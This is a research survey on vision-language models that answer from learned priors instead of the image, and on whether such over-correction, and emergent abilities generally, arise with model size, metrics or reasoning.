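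These results suggest how reasoning could make over-correction worse. A trace that opens with "dogs have four legs" may lead the model to answer "four" even if the image shows a different number. Neither study used images altered to contradict a prior, so the results don't show how often this happens.

### Are the losses over-correction or neglect of the image?

Most of the losses on ordinary pictures look like neglect of the image, since counting or locating objects in them doesn't usually involve a strong prior that contradicts the picture. Accuracy also fell on questions that need outside knowledge, which is hard to explain if reasoning mainly makes models draw more on stored knowledge. Saxena and colleagues used a step-by-step prompt to compare model sizes, but their results can't settle the question either, because their benchmarks weren't designed to contradict priors.

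Irrelevant objects can mislead a reasoning model without making it reason longer. In *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) built Idis, a set of more than 50,000 images in which a model has to classify a main object, such as a bird or a vehicle. They added up to four other objects to each scene. Some suggested the correct class, like a bird cage next to a bird. Others suggested a different class, like a bird cage next to a vehicle, and a few, like an umbrella, suggested none.

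In four open models, accuracy fell as more of these objects were added. The traces did not get longer, but more of the features they mentioned belonged to the added objects. Misleading objects lowered accuracy the most, which suggests that associations from training contributed to the errors. Accuracy was also lower when traces were longer, but Bae and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that length caused the mistakes, because they did not control how long the traces were.

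Their results on Waterbirds, an older test of visual bias, come closer to over-correction. Some of its pictures show water birds against land or land birds against water. Reasoning models did substantially worse than non-reasoning ones on these mismatched pictures, but as well or better on matching ones. The reasoning models seem to have relied more on which birds usually appear against each background. Telling them to concentrate on the bird's features reduced the problem.

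*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the other main evidence that reasoning can strengthen a prior. Its benchmark, M²CQA, has 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each comes with one true statement and two that are plausible but false. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements are that it is a ceremonial sword and that it is a hunting knife. The main measure is how often a model that accepts the true statement also accepts at least one of the false ones.

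Asking for reasoning before the answer often raised this rate, especially in Arabic and its dialects, while asking for the answer first and the reasons afterwards generally lowered it. The request to justify the answer may make the model more cautious. The reasons themselves can't lower the rate, because the model writes them after it has answered.

The test doesn't isolate priors, however. Each false statement appears in the prompt, so a model that accepts it may be following the text rather than its prior. Some pictures are also ambiguous. In a sample, pairs of human annotators agreed only 77.5% of the time on whether the picture supported a statement.

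CounterCount avoids both problems because its questions don't suggest the familiar answer and people can count the altered parts almost perfectly, so its results are better evidence about over-correction. Models gave slightly fewer familiar wrong answers on it when they reasoned. But CounterCount covers only counting, so reasoning could still strengthen priors about other things, such as which birds live near water.

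## What makes an ability emergent, and can the choice of metric create one?

The way researchers score a test can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and this probably explains many of the abilities called emergent. It doesn't explain all of them, since some thresholds remain under smoother scores. Some researchers also reject the idea that emergence requires a jump. The debate is mostly about text-only language models.

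### Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones

The best-known definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against size, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, and conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. (Jason Wei also led the PaLM study that found U-shaped scaling.)

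On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues also count a prompting method, asking for step-by-step reasoning, as emergent because it beat direct answering only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters.

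The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better data or a different design may explain the difference. The paper suggests treating emergence as a function of many related variables, including size.

The claim about prediction doesn't follow from the definition alone. A model with 1 billion parameters may fail every question on a test while another measurement of the same model shows that it is getting closer to the right answers. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, lists the difficulty of prediction as one reason emergence matters. Another reason is that developers don't specify these abilities, because they train the model only to predict the next word.

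### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently,

exact match = p<sup>k</sup>

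The table shows what happens to a five-token answer as p rises.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

As p rises from 60% to 90%, each 10-point step removes half a wrong token on average, but the exact-match score rises by 9 points in the first step and 26 in the last. A researcher who plots only exact match will see a model that can barely do the task and then a larger one that usually can.

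A small test makes the effect stronger. The model in the first row gets about one answer in 400 right, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and seeming to lack the ability completely. Testing only a few model sizes has a similar effect, because a gradual change between two distant sizes looks like a single step.

The argument assumes that p rises smoothly with model size. This is plausible because loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, usually falls smoothly as models grow. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so p = e<sup>−loss</sup> and exact match is e<sup>−k × loss</sup>.

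The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model that gets one digit wrong tends to get the others wrong too, exact match will be higher than p<sup>k</sup>. In the extreme case where all five digits are right or wrong together, exact match equals p and the metric adds no distortion. The formula therefore shows how a metric can distort results, but the metric's effect on any real test has to be measured.

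They tested this with four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model was slightly better than chance. However, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so four points can't show much about the shape of the curve between them.

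They also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score. This would be weaker evidence that the choice of metric matters if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model makes only one choice. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 24% and the most likely wrong option 28%. In a larger model, the figures are 30% and 26%. Both probabilities change only slightly, but the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The score on a whole benchmark will still jump only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues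 used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities.

The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to classify images of handwritten characters, and accuracy on single images rose gradually with size. When they gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. This is one of the few parts of the debate that involve images.

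None of this proves that emergent abilities don't exist, as the paper itself states. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual progress. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought metrics were an incomplete explanation, because the loss results did not show why the scores jumped or at what model size.

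Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have an ability. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right, so for them the jump in exact match is real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but improves smoothly under a finer one. The metric argument doesn't answer that question, but it does show that the jump alone is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

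### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss on the training text instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more training.

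Performance on eight benchmarks improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

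They repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics. The average probability of the correct option stayed flat above the threshold, as accuracy had. The Brier score improved above the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer's side, but the models had not yet beaten 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25% (lower is better). A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about which answers are right.

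This is good evidence that some thresholds are not caused by yes-or-no scoring. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, because the paper reports no smooth metrics for GSM8K, where a long solution gets credit only if the final answer is correct. The performance curves also climb gradually after the threshold, so they show a point where improvement starts more than a sudden jump.

The MMLU threshold may also arise because a model has to learn how to answer in the multiple-choice format as well as the facts. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the benchmark's jumps to learning the format. Until a model learns it, a smooth score based on the probabilities of the answer letters could stay flat even if the model's knowledge is growing.

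A threshold can also come from a hard limit on what a network can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the "mirage" explanation. The result shows that a real threshold in size is possible, but because the task is artificial, it doesn't show that the published jumps in arithmetic or exam scores have the same cause.

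### Differences between training runs

Most graphs of performance against model size plot one trained model per size. Zhao and colleagues found that such graphs can mislead even when the metric is smooth. They trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones.

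At many sizes, the runs split into those that generalised well to the longer numbers and those that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. To see how this can produce a jump, suppose a successful run scores 95%, a failed one scores 5%, and the success rate at three sizes is 20%, 45% and 70%. The average score rises steadily, from 23% to 46% to 68%, but a researcher who trains one model per size is most likely to get 5%, 5% and 95%.

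The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on each answer's worst token, which changes smoothly. So each run had either learned the method or not, and the metric did not create the difference. A typical run first succeeds at a larger size than the ability requires. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer in models of fixed depth, but most models needed to be larger.

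The researchers could not afford to train large models repeatedly, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset their final layers to random weights and trained them further on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss. Much of the split reflects whether a model learned to give a valid option letter, so it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

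Differences between training runs can also make average accuracy fall as models get larger. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A changing success rate can therefore produce a U-shaped curve. This matters for comparisons between released models, which usually include only one training run per size.

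*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) looked for the change inside the models. It used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. Every run at 160 and 410 million parameters succeeded by the end of training, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then shot up between two saved versions of the model.

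At the same time as the jump, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model needed to copy. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the later one's performance. This is causal evidence that the earlier version performed worse because it lacked these patterns. However, the researchers chose those 16 heads because they had the largest effects on the same prompt, and the main tests used only one prompt per task.

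### Can researchers predict an emergent ability?

If unpredictability is part of the definition, better forecasting would leave fewer emergent abilities. One way to improve forecasts is to measure very small chances of success. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which samples answers repeatedly until the model succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts then scores above zero, so researchers can track its improvement long before an ordinary test would detect any.

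Another approach is to train small models briefly on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that this made abilities appear in weaker models on MMLU and GSM8K, and that more training examples made them appear in still weaker models. The paper uses the size of this shift to estimate the threshold at which an ability appears without the extra training. Small models can therefore be used to predict an ability even when none of them show it on an ordinary test.

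The newest work forecasts when an ability will appear during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and tracked induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token. The time this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained induction (rank correlation 0.977), typically about 15% of training in advance.

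Howe also designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for something other than induction, and blocked the models from learning induction. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all 10 runs, while a stricter one that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already know, and it predicts when an ability will appear during a training run, not how large a model must be to develop it.

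Performance can also be unpredictable without jumping suddenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 included tasks with sudden gains, noisy results, no trend or declining performance. An unexpected result on a large model is therefore not enough to show emergence as Wei and colleagues define it.

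### A stricter standard from complex-systems science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that most of this debate is about the wrong thing. In their account, emergence happens when the parts of a system become organised in a way that allows a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict how a fluid will flow from a few bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change.

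For a language model, they want evidence that the network has formed a simplified internal representation and uses it to do the task. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation (scaling);
- the organisation changes rapidly at a critical point (criticality);
- the model works with a compressed representation (compression);
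- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities (novel bases);
- what it learns on one task helps it with others (generalisation).

A rising test score doesn't establish any of these. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last line is written, then work perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence, because the programmer supplied every part. They worry that training a language model is similar, because it adjusts each parameter to fit an enormous amount of human text. In physics, by contrast, complex behaviour can arise from simple parts that follow simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues accept that a trained system can show emergence too, but say that the evidence has to come from its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

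Krakauer and colleagues' best-known example is OthelloGPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without being shown one. The research didn't compare models of different sizes or show a jump in ability. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the case unproven, because the representation may be a large collection of rules of thumb and the evidence that the model relies on it is weak.

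This standard avoids the problem of metrics, but it is hard to meet. The attention patterns in the Pythia models are a plausible example of new internal organisation, since two simple operations, attending to the previous token and copying, explain much of the new behaviour. It is less clear how anyone would find an equally simple description of how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters handles law or medicine.

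A smooth curve can't rule out this kind of emergence either. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that a network may gain several abilities at different times, and that these jumps can average out into a smooth fall in loss. It concludes that researchers have to look inside the network to know whether a new ability has appeared.

### When one ability depends on another

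Researchers sometimes explain an emergent ability through a more basic one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who concluded that the supposed emergent abilities of language models result from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. If larger models are better at it, they will do better on many tests without gaining a new ability for each.

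Lu and colleagues treat this dependence as a reason not to call the abilities emergent. But someone who says that a behaviour emerges from reasoning is claiming that it depends on reasoning. That claim needs its own evidence, because two abilities can both improve with size without either causing the other. A researcher would have to change the model's reasoning while keeping its size and other abilities fixed, and then check whether the behaviour changes too.

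Explaining one ability by another can also leave the second ability unexplained. Baherwani and colleagues note that in-context learning can itself appear suddenly during training, and if it does, it too needs an explanation.

### Four tests of a claim of emergence

These definitions suggest four separate tests. No source requires all of them.

| Test | Who requires it | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
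| Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it | Wei and colleagues; Du and colleagues use loss instead of size | Krakauer and colleagues |
| Trends in smaller models don't predict it | Wei and colleagues, who treat it as a consequence of the first test; Schaeffer and colleagues include it in the definition they dispute | Krakauer and colleagues |
| It depends on another capability | Anyone who claims that it emerges from that capability | None of the general definitions requires it, and Lu and colleagues count it against emergence |
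| The model has a new internal organisation that explains it | Krakauer and colleagues | Wei and colleagues; Du and colleagues |

For the first two tests, the result also depends on what researchers measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, defines emergence relative to a sequence of models, a set of tasks and a metric. An ability can therefore be emergent in one model family under exact match but not in another family, or not under a smoother score, without contradiction.

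The tests can also give different results for the same ability. Continuing a repeated list in the Pythia models partly passes the first test, since the larger models always learned to do it and the smaller ones only sometimes did. Howe's forecasts of a closely related ability make it doubtful that this one passes the second test, at least for timing. The attention experiments are evidence that it passes the third and possibly the fourth. OthelloGPT may pass the fourth test, but it provides no evidence on the first because it doesn't compare model sizes.

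## Is over-correction an emergent property of reasoning?

The evidence so far doesn't support calling over-correction an emergent property of reasoning, because small models and models that answer without writing a reasoning trace over-correct too. No published paper appears to argue that it is one. The closest claims, in Vo and colleagues' work and *Bigger Is Not Better*, are about model size. There is still a reasonable case for the idea, partly because text-only models once showed a similar pattern.

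### The case for emergence

A model that answers "four" from memory when a picture shows a five-legged dog has to recognise the dog, know that dogs have four legs, and apply that rule to the dog in the picture. Applying a general rule to a particular case is a simple form of reasoning, and a model that couldn't do it wouldn't make this mistake.

This could explain why some of the weakest models seem immune. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models never over-corrected on *Mandela-Bench*, and GPT-5-Nano did much better than GPT-5 on altered illusions.

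Two results from VLMBias also link over-correction to models trained to reason. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above each picture, accuracy fell by 4.0 to 6.6 points in the three thinking models and by less than 3 points in the other two. When they showed o4-mini a labelled five-legged animal as an example, its answers sometimes questioned the label, which means the model was using its reasoning to reject evidence that conflicted with its prior.

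Neither result is strong. With the names added, all five models scored between 11% and 14%, so o3 and o4-mini lost more partly because they started higher. The doubts about labels come from a single model.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) is the precedent from text-only models. It tested them on questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. As language models got larger, they made these mistakes more often, but the later ChatGPT models mostly avoided them.

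This shows that an error can appear as models grow and then go away, but it is a poor precedent for an error caused by reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues compared the mistakes to human intuition rather than deliberate thought. The ChatGPT models stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their steps. If better reasoning had caused the mistakes, they should have become more common in ChatGPT.

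### Is there a size at which over-correction appears?

The first of the four tests of emergence requires that smaller models don't over-correct. On VLMBias they seem to, since the smaller Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral models gave the familiar wrong answer more than half the time, though not all of those answers were over-correction.

The Qwen3.5 results on *Mandela-Bench* show a threshold in model size, but it comes from knowledge, since a model has to know a famous picture before it can answer from memory. Other facts probably have thresholds at other sizes, because models learn very common facts, such as the number of legs on a dog, earlier than obscure ones.

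The second test is whether trends in smaller models fail to predict the behaviour. There was some warning, because the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model recognised 18% of famous images before any model in the family over-corrected. VLMBias can't be used for this test because it has only two model sizes per family.

Even a sudden rise in the bias rate would be weak evidence of emergence, because scoring only a model's top answer can make a gradual change look sudden. In the invented example below, four sizes of one model are tested on the image of the five-legged dog. The lead is the logit for "four" minus the logit for "five". If we count only these two answers, the probability of "four" is 1/(1 + e<sup>−lead</sup>).

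| Model | Lead of "four" | Probability of "four" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.6 | 0.35 | Five |
| Second | −0.2 | 0.45 | Five |
| Third | +0.2 | 0.55 | Four |
| Largest | +0.6 | 0.65 | Four |

The probability rises by about 10 points at each step, but the scored answer changes from right to wrong between the second and third models. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that over-correction appeared suddenly.

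On a whole benchmark, how sharply the bias rate rises depends on how much the pictures vary. Suppose the leads in the table are averages over many pictures, and the leads for individual pictures follow a bell curve around them. With a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, the bias rate would jump from 2% to 98% between the second and third models. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, it would rise gradually, from 38% to 46%, 54% and 62%. Real benchmarks are probably closer to the second case, because pictures differ in clarity and in the strength of the prior.

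No study seems to report this lead across a full range of sizes in one family. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues come closest. They graph the average logits for the pictured and usual colours in three pairs of smaller and larger models, and report that the gap widened in favour of the picture as models grew, the opposite of the invented example. They don't tabulate the gaps for each size, but they say the pictured colour led by only 0.6 to 1.0 logits in the smaller InternVL2 model and LLaVA-NeXT. With leads that small, a modest change with size could switch many answers.

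Vankadaru and DuTell measured the correct answer's lead over the prior's answer in eleven models, but their main results don't compare model sizes within a family. The ViSiP-Bench study covered several sizes, but it measured how much the picture raised the log-odds of the correct answer, not this lead.

### Does over-correction depend on reasoning?

The third test matters most for the claim about reasoning. The main VLMBias models include three that generate reasoning before they answer and two that don't. The table shows how often each gave the familiar wrong answer.

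| Model | Thinks first | All subjects | Animals | Chess pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% | 100% | 70.8% |
| o3 | Yes | 74.8% | 93.8% | 49.7% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 73.7% | 97.3% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 76.6% | 100% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.6% | 79.7% | 80.2% |

The overall rates all fall between 73.7% and 76.8%, and the average for the thinking models is only 1.5 points lower than for the non-thinking models. A model can therefore have a high bias rate without first writing a reasoning trace, and thinking is unlikely to be the main reason for the high rates.

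The small difference doesn't show that reasoning has no effect, because the five models differ in many other ways that could hide one. The average also hides large differences between subjects. The thinking models gave the familiar answer less often on chess pieces, by about 24 points on average, and more often on animals, by about 7.

The comparison has a further problem if "reasoning" means the ability to reason rather than the act of writing a trace. GPT-4.1 has some of this ability even when it answers directly, since it can work through many problems step by step when asked. All five models have the ability, so comparing them can't show whether over-correction depends on it.

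GPT-5 and Grok-4, two later thinking models, had lower bias rates, which is the opposite of what the emergence claim would suggest. However, Vo and colleagues did not test any non-thinking models from the same period for comparison.

Turning thinking on and off in the same model is a better test. On CounterCount, turning it on slightly reduced the number of familiar wrong answers. Vankadaru and DuTell found that a stronger prior made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model more likely to answer against the picture, both with and without thinking. Relying on a prior therefore doesn't require a reasoning trace, although a trace could still strengthen or weaken the effect.

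### Can larger models set a prior aside more easily?

Larger models also seem better at overcoming a prior, at least when the prompt includes examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, from October 2026, tested this by putting pictures with correct answers in the prompt before the question. Examples of counting might be enough to correct a model that can count legs but normally relies on its prior, but a few examples are unlikely to help a model that can't count legs.

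The test used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered or unusual ones. The questions covered the number of legs on an animal, an animal's colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced, and the position of one object relative to another. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. The researchers balanced the possible answers and, where they could, mixed ordinary and altered pictures, so a model couldn't do well just by learning to give unusual answers.

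Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL's 235-billion-parameter model by 27.2 points on altered pictures but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples mostly helped the models overcome their priors, since learning the answer format should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture.

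The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. The table gives the change in points for altered pictures, then for ordinary ones.

| Task | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +11.0 / −5.7 | +8.6 / 0.0 | +32.6 / −7.0 | +29.4 / −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +0.3 / +6.2 | +6.7 / +3.3 | +15.3 / −3.8 | +18.9 / +2.3 |
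| Sign shape | +2.3 / +8.8 | +4.8 / +7.5 | +12.3 / 0.0 | +15.6 / +0.2 |
| Direction | +8.5 / +6.6 | −11.5 / +0.5 | +21.0 / −0.5 | +39.8 / +3.0 |
| Relative position | +1.2 / −0.9 | −3.4 / +7.8 | +5.2 / −0.2 | +12.3 / +2.9 |

The size of these gains is uncertain because some of the paper's numbers conflict. It gives the 32-billion-parameter model's gain on altered colours as 15.3 points in one place, but elsewhere reports a rise from 70.0% to 96.7%. Weighting the table's figures by the number of altered pictures gives average gains of about 5, 2, 18 and 23 points from the smallest model to the largest. The two larger models still gain much more than the two smaller ones, but the gap between the two largest is narrower than in the headline figures.

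The large gains on direction are also hard to interpret. Every altered picture in that task showed an object facing up or down, and no ordinary picture did. The examples may have helped partly by showing the models that "up" and "down" were answers they would need.

Without examples, Qwen3-VL did worse at 32 billion parameters than at 4 billion. Its score fell from 86.7% to 80.8% on colours, counting ordinary and altered pictures together, and from 94.2% to 87.5% on sign shapes. Most of the larger model's colour mistakes were on altered animals, so over-correction may well have caused the gap on colours. With sixteen examples, the larger model did better on colours, at 92.3% to 88.2%, and the two were about equal on shapes. In the other four families tested, larger models did as well as smaller ones or better on both tasks.

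Examples improved accuracy in 23 of 25 combinations of model family and task for models with around 30 billion parameters, and in only 11 for models with roughly 3 to 4 billion. But some small models had trouble with the long prompts themselves. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL counted plain circles correctly 87.5% of the time without examples and only 26.7% of the time with sixteen. Circles in a test image have no usual number, so this drop has nothing to do with setting a prior aside.

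Small models may also make less use of the examples. Shuffling the answers in 32 examples of simple shape tasks cut the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% but barely changed the 2-billion-parameter model's. Larger models may therefore be better at learning from a prompt in general, and they can use this ability to overcome a prior when the examples are good.

The content of the examples also mattered. For the 32-billion-parameter model, sixteen examples of leg counting raised accuracy on that task from 32.1% to 54.4%. Examples of counting plain shapes raised it to 43.5%, but examples about the shapes of traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%. Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and they didn't reliably improve the counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes.

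These results seem to conflict with the VLMBias test in which two labelled examples and a hint barely helped o4-mini. The in-context learning paper attributes that failure to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. The two studies also tested different models, and GPT-4.1 improved a great deal in the same VLMBias test.

Thinking made little difference to the results with examples. Qwen3-VL's Thinking versions did about as well as its ordinary ones at both 4 and 32 billion parameters. In Gemma 4, thinking helped the small E4B model but gave the 31-billion-parameter one no consistent gain. The researchers limited thinking to 1,024 tokens, so longer reasoning might have helped more. The improvement with size doesn't seem to depend on writing a reasoning trace.

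### Do larger models work differently inside?

The fourth test requires a new internal organisation that explains the behaviour. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* examined which image tokens a model attended to while answering. Some tokens mainly identified the subject, such as a peacock, while others showed the detail in question, such as its legs. With sixteen examples, attention shifted from the subject tokens to the detail tokens in both tested sizes of Qwen3-VL and both tested sizes of Gemma 4. The small and large models therefore appear to respond to the examples in the same way, though the large ones gain more accuracy from the shift.

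The researchers also blocked the tokens that identified the subject. When the model was given no examples, this raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's accuracy at counting legs from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens lowered it to 28.2%. In Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors. The experiment can't show whether the effect is new in large models, because it covered only these two.

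Vankadaru and DuTell found that models use the same route through the network whether or not the picture conflicts with the prior, which is also evidence against a special mechanism for over-correction. But most of this work on model internals didn't cover the families where over-correction rose with size, so a change there could have gone unnoticed.

### Other explanations

At least three other explanations could account for a rise in over-correction with model size. They can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

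| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Larger models have memorised more | Over-correction rises with how well a model knows a fact, and size adds little once that is equal |
| Post-training rewards the expected answer | A model over-corrects more after post-training than before it |
| Training includes too few altered pictures | Training on such pictures, or on careful counting, reduces over-correction |
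| It emerges from reasoning | Of two models with the same size, vision and knowledge, the better reasoner over-corrects more |

Vo and colleagues favour the first explanation. It fits their results for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, and also the knowledge threshold in Qwen3.5. It also explains why models with no reasoning mode over-correct. But GPT-5 had a lower bias rate than o3 and GPT-4.1, and it is unlikely to know fewer common facts. Knowledge alone therefore can't determine how often a model over-corrects.

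Post-training might affect over-correction because the expected answer to an ordinary question is usually right, so giving it often earns a reward. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, accuracy at copying unusual words fell more steeply with model size in models that had extra training to be helpful, which fits this explanation. But Vankadaru and DuTell tested the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo-VL before and after reinforcement learning, and an InternVL3.5 model at four stages of training. At every stage, a stronger prior favoured the familiar answer. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't create the effect in MiMo-VL, although it may have changed its strength.

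Models trained to mark each object they count did much better on altered animals, which gives the third explanation some support. The gains from examples also fit this explanation, because examples give a model practice with altered pictures that its training may have lacked. But altered pictures are presumably rare in the training data of both small and large models, so this explanation alone doesn't predict that larger models will over-correct more. It would have to be combined with another difference, such as larger models' better memory for what is usual.
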